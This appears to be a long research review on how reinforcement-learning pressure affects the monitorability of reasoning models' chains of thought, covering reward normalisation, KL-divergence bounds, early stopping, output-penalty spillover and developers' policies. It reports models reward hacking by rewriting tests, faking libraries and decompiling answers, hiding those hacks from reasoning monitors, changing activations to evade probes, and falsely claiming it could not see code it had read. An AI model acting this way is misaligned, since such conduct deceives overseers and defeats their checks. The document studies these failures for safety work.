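The simplest remedy is to leave out the division by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed this for a different reason: the division gives too much weight to very easy and very hard questions. Without it, the advantage is the reward minus the mean reward, so a penalty one hundredth the size has one hundredth of the effect.

Another remedy normalises each reward separately. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, first compute one advantage for each reward within the group, then multiply each by its weight and add them up. The order matters, because a weight applied before the normalisation would cancel as before. In the eight-attempt example, the outcome advantages are all zero and the CoT advantages are multiplied by $\lambda$:

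| Method | Flagged attempt, $\lambda = 0.01$ | Flagged attempt, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the total by its standard deviation | −2.65 | −2.65 |
| No division | −0.009 | −0.875 |
| Normalise separately, then weight | −0.026 | −2.65 |

Liu and colleagues add a final step that divides all the advantages in a batch by their overall standard deviation. This keeps training stable but brings back part of the problem. If outcomes differ in only 5% of the groups, the standard deviation is about 0.22, and dividing by it makes a weight of 0.01 act like one of 0.045. If outcomes tie within every group, the weight cancels out, so its size no longer matters. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale updates according to their recent size, could have a similar effect even without this step.

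A developer can also discard tied groups. According to Bay and Yearick, the training recipe in *DAPO* (2025) replaces any group whose attempts all pass or all fail. This removes the problem as long as the filter uses only outcomes. A filter based on total reward would keep the eight-attempt group, because the flag makes its total rewards differ. Replacing groups also requires more computation. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, it took about 3.5 times as many samples.

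Leaving out the division also has a drawback. In the same simulation, the hardest quarter of the prompts reached an average success rate of 99% with the division and 88% without it. Liu and colleagues found a larger effect when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools. The model received between −3 and 3 points depending on how correct the call was, and 1 point for using the required format. It used the correct format in 76% of its responses when trained with the division and in none when trained without it, although it learned to make the calls about equally well either way.

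Liu and colleagues treat this as a failure and suggest that training became unstable. A developer who wants a small reward to have little influence might see it more favourably. Results from one small model aren't enough to tell which reading is right, but DeepSeek-V3.2 was also trained without the division, so the choice is a practical one for large models.

### Why a smaller weight may change little

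Even when the algorithm applies a reward's weight as intended, lowering the weight may not reduce the behaviour being rewarded. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics with one reward for correct answers and another for responses of at most 4,000 tokens. Before training, 86% of its responses to a set of competition problems were too long. Training reduced this to 2% with the ordinary group-relative method and 0.2% when the two rewards were normalised separately.

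They then lowered the weight on length. The share of overlong responses hardly changed with either method at 0.75 or 0.5, and clearly increased only at 0.25. Separate normalisation preserves the weights, so cancellation can't be the whole explanation. Liu and colleagues attribute the result to keeping a response short being much easier than solving the problem, so the model gets the length reward almost regardless of its weight. The same would apply to a penalty on incriminating reasoning if the model could easily leave that reasoning out.

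The closest evidence on penalties from a monitor is still the finding by Wong and colleagues that harsher or more frequent interventions lead to more evasion. Their models wrote no reasoning, so the finding doesn't establish a safe penalty weight for a monitor that reads it. Their training also divided by the standard deviation, so a penalty's nominal size didn't reliably indicate its effect.

### A limit on how far the model can move

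A different approach limits the model instead of the reward by penalizing it for drifting from a reference model, usually a copy from before reinforcement learning. The penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how differently two models distribute probability over their responses. Under certain conditions, this penalty strictly limits what a CoT reward can do, even when the model loses nothing by concealment.

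Let $y$ be a complete attempt at a prompt, including the reasoning and the output. Training then tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\bigl[R_{\text{out}}(y)\bigr] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the model being trained and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference. To find the best $\pi$, define a new distribution

$$\pi_0(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R_{\text{out}}(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

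with $Z$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into $\beta \log Z$ minus $\beta$ times the divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi_0$. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. The best policy is therefore $\pi_0$ itself.

Adding a CoT reward replaces $R_{\text{out}}$ with $R_{\text{out}} + \lambda C$, and the best policy becomes

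$$\pi_\lambda(y) = \pi_0(y)\, \frac{e^{\lambda C(y)/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\bigl[e^{\lambda C/\beta}\bigr]}$$

If $C$ is −1 for flagged attempts and 0 for the rest, the top of the fraction lies between $e^{-\lambda/\beta}$ and 1. The bottom is an average of such values, so it lies in the same range. This gives

$$e^{-\lambda/\beta} \;\le\; \frac{\pi_\lambda(y)}{\pi_0(y)} \;\le\; e^{\lambda/\beta}$$

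The CoT reward can raise or lower the probability of any attempt by at most a factor of $e^{\lambda/\beta}$, compared with what it would have been without that reward. The same bound holds for a reasoning trace on its own, since its probability is the sum over all the outputs that might follow it. When $\lambda/\beta$ is small, these probabilities can change by at most a fraction of about $\lambda/\beta$.

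Suppose that without a CoT reward, flagged hacks would outnumber unflagged ones by 19 to 1, so the monitor's recall would be 95%. At $\lambda/\beta = 1$, the penalty divides this ratio by $e$, which leaves about 7 to 1 and lowers recall to 87%. At $\lambda/\beta = 4$, it divides the ratio by $e^4$, which leaves about 0.35 to 1 and lowers recall to 26%.

To see what happens to hacking itself, let 80% of attempts be hacks without the CoT reward, and assume that the monitor never flags honest work:

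| $\lambda/\beta$ | Hacks | Recall | Missed hacks, as a share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 95% | 4% |
| 1 | 62% | 87% | 8% |
| 2 | 42% | 72% | 12% |
| 4 | 21% | 26% | 16% |

These numbers are invented, but the trade-off follows from the formula. A ratio low enough to preserve most of the recall leaves most of the hacking in place. A higher ratio removes about three-quarters of the hacks but quadruples the number that get past the monitor.

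### When the bound fails

The bound assumes that training reaches the exact optimum and that the model can set the probability of each attempt independently. Most runs stop short of the optimum. A real network also uses the same weights for every prompt, so it may learn to leave out plans on one kind of task and then leave them out on others, where the penalty alone would have had less effect. The formula also assumes a fixed monitor. If the developer changes the monitor partway through training, the model can exploit the errors of each version in turn.

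The divergence penalty also has to stay in force and be measured from the same reference. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that some versions of group-relative training use the current policy as the reference. Each time the reference moves, the CoT reward can shift the odds by another factor of up to $e^{\lambda/\beta}$. Four rounds at $\lambda/\beta = 1$, each trained to its optimum, would reduce recall to 26%, the same as a single round at $\lambda/\beta = 4$.

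Dividing by the standard deviation undermines the bound more directly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that group-relative training usually puts the divergence penalty in the loss rather than the reward. The division therefore enlarges the reward but not the penalty. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that the resulting optimum doesn't have the exponential form used here, and that the penalty's effective weight falls as a policy concentrates on one output.

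The eight-attempt example shows roughly how much the division matters. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.04$, the ratio $\lambda/\beta$ is 0.25, and a recall of 95% could fall only to about 94%. But the division widens the gap between flagged and unflagged attempts from 0.01 to 3.02. This raises the effective ratio in that group to about 76, and the bound then allows almost any drop in recall.

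Finally, the bound limits only how much the CoT reward can change recall, and recall may be poor even without that reward. The divergence penalty itself can make it poor. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of UK AISI trained 32-billion-parameter models on coding problems that were almost too hard to solve honestly. They told the models about flaws in the tests and asked them not to exploit them, but the models learned to do so anyway. With the penalty at $\beta = 0.02$, one model, Olmo-3, consistently exploited the flaws without describing the hack in its reasoning, though it described the hack openly when trained without the penalty. A second model already hid about 70% of its hacks without the penalty, and hid nearly all of them with it.

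The proposed explanation is that the reference model seldom writes about hacking, so a penalty for diverging from it discourages such sentences. When the model can carry out the hack without them, the outcome reward does not counteract this pressure. Applying the penalty only to the output roughly halved the problem. But it would also remove the limit on how far the reasoning can move from the reference model, which is a drawback for a developer who wants the divergence penalty as protection.

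### Whether developers keep the divergence penalty

Training methods differ on whether to keep the penalty. *DAPO* dropped it because a model learning to write long chains of thought moves far from its starting point anyway. *APO* (2025), which studied models that handle images as well as text, found that without the penalty reasoning improved faster at first but later declined as the model forgot what it had known. When *Target Policy Optimization* removed the penalty from group-relative training with rare rewards, errors increased during training. According to Golechha and colleagues, most open pipelines for leading models, including DeepSeek's and Kimi's, keep the penalty or something close to it, while the practice of closed laboratories isn't public.

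When developers do keep it, they often set $\beta$ too low to help. *Target Policy Optimization* used 0.04 in its controlled experiments and 0.001 when training a language model on school mathematics. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and no division by the standard deviation, a $\beta$ of 0.04 would let recall fall from 95% to 61%, and 0.02 would let it fall to 11%. At 0.001, the permitted factor has more than 40 digits.

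Raising $\beta$ tightens the bound, but it also limits useful learning. At $\beta = 0.1$, an outcome reward of 1 can improve the odds of success by a factor of at most $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. That is plenty for a task the model already solves once in a hundred attempts, but if the model solves a task only once in a million attempts, training could raise its success rate to at most about 2%. Developers who want reinforcement learning to produce new abilities therefore have a reason unrelated to monitoring to keep $\beta$ low.

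Wong and colleagues trained with both a divergence penalty and division by the standard deviation, and their models still learned to evade monitors. Using a divergence penalty is therefore only weak reassurance that a model won't learn to do so. The result is consistent with the bound, because dividing by the standard deviation breaks one of the bound's conditions.

### Stopping early

A developer can also limit the pressure by training for less time. In the toy model of OpenAI's experiment, each kind of attempt becomes more common in proportion to $e^{t\,r_k}$, where $t$ is the amount of training. This is the same formula as the optimum with a divergence penalty, with $t$ in place of $1/\beta$. Stopping at $t therefore limits the effect of the CoT reward to a factor of $e^{\lambda t}$, and halving the training lowers this limit as much as halving the weight $\lambda$.

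In a real run, $t$ corresponds loosely to the number of updates multiplied by their size. Normalisation can cancel $\lambda$ but not the number of updates, so early stopping still imposes some limit after a cap has failed. Early stopping limits learning from the outcome reward in the same way.

In a coding task studied by Anwar and colleagues, the model earned a reward of 1 for passing two visible tests, plus or minus 1 depending on the monitor's verdict on its reasoning. Hacking fell for about the first 400 of 1,500 steps, then returned as the model learned to fool the monitor. A different monitor model also delayed the hacking without preventing it. Baker and colleagues saw the corresponding change at a similar point, about a quarter of the way through their run. The agreement is probably a coincidence, since researchers choose how long a run lasts.

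Anwar and colleagues found no comparable period of improvement on their other two main tasks, solving mathematics problems with a loophole and translating theorems into a formal language. On both, the monitor's accuracy dropped even when the model trained on the outcome reward alone, and adding the monitor to the reward only slowed the rise in hacking. A safe number of training steps on one task is therefore a poor guide to the safe number on another.

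Stopping early also assumes that the harm comes late. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 of 500 steps. Accuracy dropped over those steps and recovered only later, so stopping at step 100 would have kept the shortened reasoning and missed the recovery. When Wong and colleagues penalised a model using a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, the model first found hacks that the probe already missed and only later changed its activations to evade it. Stopping between the two stages would have prevented the change in activations but not the hacking, which had already begun.

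A developer needs an independent measure of hacking to choose the moment. OpenAI had such a measure only because it built its tasks around a recognisable hack.

Tracking monitorability instead requires a comparison run without the CoT reward, because with some training data monitorability rises early even without one, as in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*. Suppose it would have risen from 0.70 to 0.80 without a CoT reward but stays at 0.70 with one. The flat score looks harmless, but the CoT reward has prevented a gain of 0.10. The comparison must use the same data and probably needs several runs, because Wong and colleagues found that hacking can emerge earlier or later in runs that differ only in data order.

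A developer who notices the change late could remove the CoT reward and continue training on outcomes, but this wouldn't necessarily reverse the change. If open and hidden hacks pass the tests equally often, the outcome reward won't push the model back toward open ones. Open hacks would become common again only if writing the plan down helped them succeed.

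## Keeping the reward blind to reasoning: the argument and the price

A cap, a divergence penalty or an early stop protects the reasoning only if the developer knows something hard to find out, such as how much reward a model would lose by concealing a hack. The alternative is to set $\lambda = 0$ and use the chain of thought only for monitoring. OpenAI has argued for something close to this since March 2025, though its advice is less strict than some of its supporters suggested.

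### What OpenAI recommended

Baker and colleagues argue that developers should avoid putting strong pressure on a model's chain of thought, even though such pressure sometimes produces a better model. A chain of thought tends to reveal misbehaviour when the reward doesn't depend on its content. Strong pressure can teach the model to hide the misbehaviour instead of giving it up, and developers can't reliably tell when the hiding begins.

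The conclusion also depends on a judgement about value, which an inequality makes explicit. Let $g$ be the gain from rewarding the reasoning, $p$ the chance that this leads to hiding, $d$ the chance that the developer notices in time to undo it, and $L$ the loss if the reasoning stops being informative and nobody notices. The reward is worth using only if

$$g > p\,(1-d)\,L$$

Suppose $L$ is 50 times $g$, $p$ is 10% and $d$ is 50%. The expected loss is then 2.5 times the gain, so the developer should not use the reward. If $d$ rises to 90%, the expected loss falls to half the gain, and the reward is worth using.

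OpenAI recommends against applying "strong optimization pressure directly to the CoTs of frontier reasoning models", and later asks developers to "refrain from applying strong supervision directly to CoTs". This wording doesn't rule out a weak reward, though OpenAI would treat one with extreme caution, or indirect pressure that reaches the reasoning through the output. Neither text defines "strong", and the weight $\lambda$ can't be used to define it, because a penalty of 0.01 can have as much effect as a penalty of 1 when every attempt passes.

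*The Most Forbidden Technique* draws a much harder line: train only on the final output, and never on the method that produced it or on any technique for inspecting that method. It also treats every use of a monitor's findings as a little pressure on the reasoning, which developers should spend carefully. The two positions differ most on ordinary engineering practices:

| Practice | OpenAI's 2025 advice | Outputs-only rule |
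|---|---|---|
| Veto on flagged reasoning | Advises against it | Forbids it |
| Small penalty on flagged reasoning | Urges extreme caution | Forbids it |
| Weak reward for keeping to one language | Doesn't rule it out | Forbids it |
| Penalty on bad outputs | Allows it | Allows it |
| Repairing a task after the monitor flags a hack | Allows it | Counts it as slight pressure |

Four months later, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* took up the same concern. Its 41 authors, who included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, asked frontier developers to build evaluations of monitorability, publish the results in system cards, and consider the scores when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. They did not recommend a ban. A developer whose model became less monitorable during training might go back to an earlier checkpoint. Another might accept slightly less monitorable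 reasoning if supervising that reasoning made the model much better aligned. The authors also warned that firm commitments to preserve the chain of thought in its current form could get in the way of more effective safety measures.

### Objections to the argument

The best objection to relying on unrewarded reasoning comes from Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. In a comment quoted in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Hubinger agreed that it would probably be better not to optimise against the chain of thought, but worried that people saw this as a panacea. A sufficiently smart deceptive model, he argued, can simply choose not to reveal its deception there. Keeping the reward blind to the reasoning prevents training from giving the model a reason to hide its deception, but doesn't remove any reason the model already has.

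Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, makes a claim in *An Alien Mind* that is narrow enough to hold despite this. If developers scale up training on the outcomes of reasoning but not on the reasoning itself, the model has "no direct incentive in training to hide any misaligned ideas or objectives". The model may still have bad tendencies that it can act on without writing out any reasoning. The developer can monitor only the extra ability that the model gets from reasoning in text.

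That extra ability now covers less of what models do. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent, so $L$ is probably falling. This might lead a developer to use the reasoning for training while it is still useful, but $p$ may be rising at the same time, because much of the remaining openness may be habit, which a penalty can remove without lowering outcome reward. Reasoning is also useful for research, even if monitoring it doesn't catch everything. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI development, wrote in 2025 that its main benefit was for alignment science, because researchers can study how a training environment shapes what a model actually thinks.

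The evidence that pressure leads to hiding is easier to challenge. OpenAI's original experiment made the hack easy to carry out without planning, and its later penalty on three topics did little damage. A reward that doesn't conflict with the outcome reward may do none. A rule against every CoT reward would also forbid training models to reason more informatively, which Bakker and Anwar found may be feasible. These are good reasons to doubt a total ban, but weaker reasons to doubt OpenAI's advice, which requires only that strong pressure *can* lead to hiding. To know that a particular reward is harmless, a developer would have to know in advance which hacks the tests will reward. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes the same effect in a later, small training run at Google, where a penalty reached the reasoning by accident and the share of hacks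 that the model didn't mention rose.

Developers can also detect when models hide their reasoning better than they could in March 2025. Guan and colleagues trained simple models to obscure their reasoning, and the team's evaluations detected this. With tests like these, a developer could put some reward pressure on the reasoning, measure monitorability during training, and roll back if it drops.

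Each evaluation covers only one property of one kind of behaviour, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. A well-behaved model also gives evaluators few cases of misbehaviour to score, so Guan and colleagues included neutral tests, such as whether a monitor can tell which theorem a model used to solve a problem. In current models, scores on these neutral tests correlate somewhat with scores on tests of misbehaviour, but OpenAI calls it an open question how well they predict real failures.

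Baker and colleagues concede that if they had a measure of cheating that worked across all environments, they could stop training early and get a more capable model that was equally safe. A good enough test would therefore remove most of the case for their advice.

### What a blind reward costs

The most uncomfortable consequence of keeping the reward blind to reasoning is that the developer has to reward hacks it knows about. Deleting flagged attempts from the training data doesn't solve this. Hacks the model reveals in its reasoning would then get no reinforcement, but hidden ones would, so the model would still do better by hiding them. To stop rewarding known hacks while keeping the reward blind, the developer has to change the grader so that both kinds fail, or drop the whole task.

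The developer also gives up the early gains from training on the monitor, and the lower rate of hacking that outlasted them. In the toy model of OpenAI's experiment, the blind reward produces a model that hacks more often, but the monitor catches most of the hacks. After an amount of training $t = 6$, 98% of attempts are hacks if the reward is blind and 56% if it includes the veto. The monitor misses hacks in 7% of all attempts under the blind reward and 50% under the veto.

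Unrestricted reasoning may also be unfit to show to users. A model asked for help with a dangerous chemical might write down information about it before deciding to refuse. Training the reasoning to comply with usage policies would solve that problem, but might also teach the model to leave harmful intentions out of it. OpenAI instead hid the reasoning of o1-preview, its first public reasoning model. Pachocki says this was to protect the chain of thought from supervision pressure in the long term. A secondary reason was to stop competitors from training their own models on it.

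When developers hide a model's reasoning, users can't inspect it or report problems. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* considered recommending that developers show the reasoning so that more people could check it. It made no recommendation either way, because publishing the reasoning puts developers under legal and reputational pressure to make it look safe.

### Two monitorability taxes

Baker and colleagues use the term "monitorability tax" for all the sacrifices a developer makes to keep reasoning monitorable, such as deploying a slightly weaker model or paying more to run it.

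Guan and colleagues also use the term "monitorability tax" when a developer chooses, after training, to run a smaller model for longer instead of a larger one briefly. They trained a family of models whose pretraining compute spanned two orders of magnitude, then gave each the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and coding. They ran every model at several levels of reasoning effort, which sets how long it thinks, and compared monitorability between models with similar scores on three standard benchmarks. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could often match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. OpenAI's summary applies the term both to the extra computing this takes and to the small loss of capability that may come with it.

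The computing needed to generate a token is roughly proportional to the model's size. Suppose a large model has ten times as many parameters as a small one and writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning. It uses as much computing as the small model would for 20,000 tokens. If the small model needs 30,000 tokens to do equally well, the tax is 50% more computing per answer, and the monitor has fifteen times as much text to read. The user may also wait longer, a delay that Guan and colleagues left out.

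Each model was trained only once, and the medium-sized model didn't fit the trend, so the size of the tax is uncertain. The benchmarks also resembled the training tasks. A smaller model that matches a larger one on those benchmarks could do worse on unfamiliar tasks, which would make the real tax higher.

Developers can use less compute by asking the model a follow-up question only when something looks wrong. After the model has answered, and while its earlier reasoning is still in context, they can ask, for example, whether it did anything "sketchy". Guan and colleagues found that follow-up questions improved monitorability, especially when the original reasoning was short. The follow-up answers alone helped somewhat, but most of the benefit came from the reasoning the model wrote before them.

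These two taxes are separate. A developer can keep its rewards blind and still deploy a large model that writes out little of its reasoning, or it can run a small model that writes at length but has learned in training what to leave out. Someone who wants informative reasoning may have to accept both taxes.

People disagree about whether companies will accept the disadvantages of keeping reasoning readable. Kokotajlo predicted in 2025 that researchers would find more efficient ways for models to reason, in forms that people can't read. Executives would then have to give up readable reasoning, fall behind their competitors, or coordinate with them and with governments, and Kokotajlo expected most to give it up. *The Most Forbidden Technique* is more hopeful, arguing that customers would pay several times as much for important work if it were 10% more reliable. That argument works for failures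 that customers notice, but it gives companies much less reason to guard against rare disasters that would mostly harm other people.

### Substitutes for a reward on reasoning

A separate model can summarise or clean up the reasoning to make it presentable to users, while the original stays unrestricted for the monitor to read. *The Most Forbidden Technique* suggests showing users the full reasoning whenever it is safe and a summary when it isn't. The separation holds only as long as users' reactions to the summaries don't affect the reward.

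The best substitute for penalizing reasoning about reward hacks is to repair the task. In OpenAI's frontier run, one of the two widespread hacks ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other raised an error that made the testing software skip them. The researchers noticed the first hack at about the same time as the monitor flagged it, but the monitor flagged the second before they noticed it. Once engineers close a loophole, a hack that relies on it gets no reward, whatever the model wrote beforehand, whereas a penalty on the reasoning lowers the reward only when the model writes openly about the hack.

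Repairs take work, though, and engineers can fix a hack only after someone finds it. Many hacks are also specific to one task, so fixing them helps only with that task. In one case, the model wrote a fake version of the data-analysis library pandas and deleted or replaced 19 other files to make the tests pass. In another, it found a compiled copy of the reference solution that someone had forgotten to remove, and decompiled it.

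A developer can also penalise bad outputs using a monitor that reads the model's actions but not its reasoning, so the penalty doesn't depend on whether the reasoning reveals the hack. But such a monitor can miss many hacks. Baker and colleagues' action-only monitor caught 80% of the hacks that skipped tests, but only 40% of those that ended the program early. Suppose an uncaught hack always earns a reward of 1, a caught hack earns 0, and honest work earns 0.4 on average. Skipping tests then earns an average of 0.2, less than honest work, but ending the program early earns 0.6, so the model should keep doing it. This calculation also assumes that the monitor's recall stays constant while the model trains against it, and Wong and colleagues found that models learn to evade output monitors too.

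Baker and colleagues also mention supervising only part of the reasoning. They didn't test this, but the conflict framework gives a reason it might work. Suppose the model writes its trace in two marked sections, and the reward depends on only one, while the monitor reads both. A model that plans a hack openly in the unrewarded section can still earn full reward for the other, so the reward for reasoning need not conflict with the reward for the task. But the same network writes both sections, so a habit of leaving things out of one could spread to the other.

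### The older case for supervising the process

Before reasoning models, many safety researchers favoured process supervision, which is nearly the opposite of a blind reward. They recommended it because rewarding results alone can reinforce a right answer that the model reached by wrong steps.

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on final answers with feedback on reasoning steps, using school mathematics problems. Both methods produced about the same number of correct answers, but more of those answers rested on faulty reasoning when feedback covered only the final answer. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found that a grader trained on individual steps was better at picking out correct solutions to competition problems than one trained only on final answers. Baker, one of Lightman's co-authors, later led OpenAI's work on obfuscation. In 2022, Ought urged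 developers to prefer process supervision to pure outcome optimisation as a way of preventing catastrophic failures.

A reward blind to reasoning still reinforces doctored tests as strongly as an honest repair, so the complaint about outcome rewards remains valid. Process supervision also remains attractive where no one can check the outcome, as with a plan whose results won't be known for years. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* acknowledges that process supervision might help developers supervise such tasks and make models reason more safely.

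Ought's description of process supervision as "safety by construction" has held up less well. It assumes that the steps a model writes are the steps that produce its answer. If the model can reach the answer some other way, training on the steps can teach it to write steps that score well but don't show how it reached the answer. The early experiments were unlikely to reveal this problem. Lightman and colleagues used their grader to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them, so that model could not learn which steps the grader scored highly. Readers of a mathematics solution also want to see its steps, whereas a reasoning model writes its chain of thought before the answer and can leave it out of what the user sees.

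That difference allows a partial compromise. A developer can ask the model to include a justification in its output and have people or another model grade it step by step, while keeping the chain of thought out of the reward. Errors in the justification then lower the reward, and the monitor still has reasoning that no grader has read. This gives up some of what the earlier researchers wanted, because a model can write a sound justification for an answer it reached by other means.

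### What developers say they do

Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and Dragan and Popa give the accidental run as an example of why. That run was a small exception. It was not part of any production model, according to passages from Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

*The Most Forbidden Technique* quotes the AI safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish, who wrote in March 2025 that Anthropic had also said it followed a policy like the one OpenAI recommended. This remark is secondhand and old, so it is weak evidence about how Anthropic trains its current models.

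OpenAI's rule has become stricter than its published advice. Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that the company had "strived to maintain the rule of not supervising the reasoning process", with no exception for weak supervision. OpenAI also follows the recommendation to publish evaluations. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra has nearly 30 pages on monitorability, including tests in which the model tries to evade its monitor. When researchers began to argue about how little Astra writes down, Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 paper that asked for such disclosures.

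"Strived" doesn't mean the rule was always followed, and Pachocki explains why following it is getting harder. Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those interactions. o1-preview thought for a while and then answered, so it was clear where its reasoning stopped. But if an agent works out part of its plan in messages to other agents, a grader that reads those messages is also reading some of the agent's reasoning.

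## Pressure on reasoning that the reward never reads

Even when reasoning and output are clearly separated, a reward based only on the output still changes the reasoning. OpenAI's advice in 2025 allowed developers to penalise bad outputs, as long as the monitor used for the penalty had no access to the chain of thought. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, which Drori and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, reports that this kind of training can also obscure misbehaviour in the reasoning. They call the effect spillover and propose two causes.

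### How an output penalty reaches the reasoning

One cause is that the same network writes both the reasoning and the output. If training teaches it not to mention cheating in the output, it may stop mentioning cheating in the reasoning too, even though the reward doesn't favour that change.

The other cause is that the model writes its output with its reasoning in view. A trace that mentions cheating makes an output that mentions cheating more likely. Suppose the developer subtracts $\mu$ from the reward whenever a monitor flags the output. The average penalty that follows a given trace $z$ is

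$$\mu \,\Pr(\text{output flagged} \mid x, z)$$

which depends on $z$ even though the monitor never reads it. Say the penalty is 0.5, and the monitor flags the output 60% of the time after an open trace and 10% of the time after a quiet one. An open trace then costs 0.30 on average and a quiet one 0.05. Training favours the quiet trace just as if the developer had put a CoT penalty of 0.25 on open ones.

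A quiet hack gets more reward than an open one when $\mu(a-b)$ exceeds the cost of concealment $\kappa$, where $a$ and $b$ are the flag rates after open and quiet traces. But the gap between $a$ and $b$ can close during training. Once the model keeps signs of cheating out of its output regardless of what its trace contains, both rates are near zero and this pressure disappears. How much open reasoning remains therefore depends partly on whether the output adapts before the reasoning does.

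### Spillover in small experiments

lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues (2025) reported the team's early results in *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on puzzles. In one puzzle, the model learned which objects set off a detector and had to predict whether a new object would. It earned a reward of 1 for a correct answer and lost a little reward, up to a limit, each time it used the word "detector" in its final output. Across many runs, the word became rarer in the reasoning too, and in one hand-picked run it vanished.

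The other task was impossible to do honestly. The model had to find the size of the largest island in a grid of 0s and 1s and submit it to a checking script, but the researchers had added a random number to the stored answer. To pass, the model had to read the stored answer from the script or rewrite the script. When the researchers penalised the phrase "ground truth" (the script's name for the stored answer) in the output, the model almost stopped using it in its reasoning, usually writing "answer" instead, but passed as often as before.

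Swapping one word for another would hardly affect a monitor that understands what it reads. Tomek Korbak, a lead author of *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, pointed out that penalising a single word may only make the model less likely to write that word anywhere. A version with a language model as judge is harder to dismiss. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, read the short explanation that accompanied each command, but not the command or the reasoning, and the model lost reward for talking about reading the script. Early in training, the model wrote openly in its reasoning that it had read the script. Later, it used its reasoning only to attempt the puzzle again and didn't mention the script. In most attempts, it also claimed in its output that it couldn't see the code, even though it read the code in that same turn.

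Runs with the judge's penalty passed 82.6% of the time, compared with 93.8% without it. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind didn't find this very alarming, because the hack took little or no reasoning, there was only one task, the model could earn reward only by hacking, and the penalty came about as close to grading the reasoning as a penalty can without taking it as input. Shah noted that the judge's measure of open talk in the reasoning fell from about 0.32 to 0.13 while the pass rate fell by 11 points. That could mean hiding lowers performance, or that the penalty reduced some of the bad behaviour.

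lukemarks and colleagues accepted the caveats but replied that a run four times as long had brought the measure down to 0.05 with a pass rate of 87%. More training had made the reasoning less open and won back some of the lost performance. They also hadn't needed to search for the effect, since the two penalised phrases were the first they tried. One long run doesn't settle what hiding costs, but the judge experiment is good evidence that spillover happens. It says little about its size in a frontier model.

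Some readers expected spillover to be weaker in larger models and in models with more reasoning training, because those models should distinguish better between thinking and answering. This is plausible, but the note does not test it. OpenAI found that larger models also have somewhat more control over their reasoning. That control could help a model keep its reasoning transparent when its output is penalized, or help it remove the penalized content from both.

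### Separate models and separate rewards

If habits learned from rewarding the output spread to the reasoning through shared weights, a developer can use separate models for the two. In a scheme based on a proposal by Kokotajlo, one model, the "mind", writes the reasoning, and another, the "face", reads it and writes the output. Reinforcement learning trains both models together but keeps their weights separate, so what the face learns about presentation doesn't change the mind's weights.

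On the detector puzzle, separate models sometimes preserved the penalised word in the reasoning, but results varied widely between runs. On the impossible task, they raised "ground truth" above its level in the ordinary penalised runs in only 5 of 10 runs. One reason may be that the mind still received the whole reward, including the penalty. Training therefore still reinforced traces that omitted the penalised wording if they led the face to write a more acceptable output.

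Running two models also takes more memory and compute, because both sets of weights have to stay in memory and the face has to process the prompt and reasoning again before it can write. In the discussion under *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, the researchers said this would at most double the compute. Their own runs took 30% longer, with two models of the same size and no attempt to optimise. A smaller face should need less compute, and writing up a conclusion is easier than reaching it.

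The same discussion contains a remedy for the remaining pressure. Let $g_z$ be the change in the weights that makes the reasoning more likely, and $g_o$ the change that makes the output more likely. An ordinary update multiplies both by the whole reward, which here is a task reward plus a (negative) output penalty:

$$(R_{\text{task}} + R_{\text{pen}})\,(g_z + g_o)$$

The modified update keeps the penalty away from the reasoning tokens:

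$$R_{\text{task}}\, g_z + (R_{\text{task}} + R_{\text{pen}})\, g_o$$

For a hack that passes the tests and a penalty of 0.5, the tokens receive these rewards:

| Attempt | Reasoning, ordinary | Reasoning, modified | Output, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open trace, output admits the hack | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Open trace, output doesn't | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Quiet trace, output doesn't | 1 | 1 | 1 |

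Under the ordinary update, open traces earn less on average because the case in the first row happens more often after them. Under the modified update, all three traces earn the same.

Withholding some rewards from the reasoning does not require a second model, though group-relative training would have to compute an advantage for each reward separately. It does require the rewards to be separate. If a preference model gives the whole answer one score for being correct, polite and harmless, the developer cannot withhold only part of that score from the reasoning.

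The note only proposed the modified update. The ICLR paper reports that its two mitigations, one for each cause, achieved a Pareto improvement over regular training, improving monitorability or task performance without worsening either.

Each fix used alone leaves the other cause in place. With both, the mind learns only from the task reward. The drawback is that a penalty on harmful outputs can no longer teach the model to reason toward a better answer. Any flaw in the task reward also still affects the reasoning through training.

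### When the task reward is wrong

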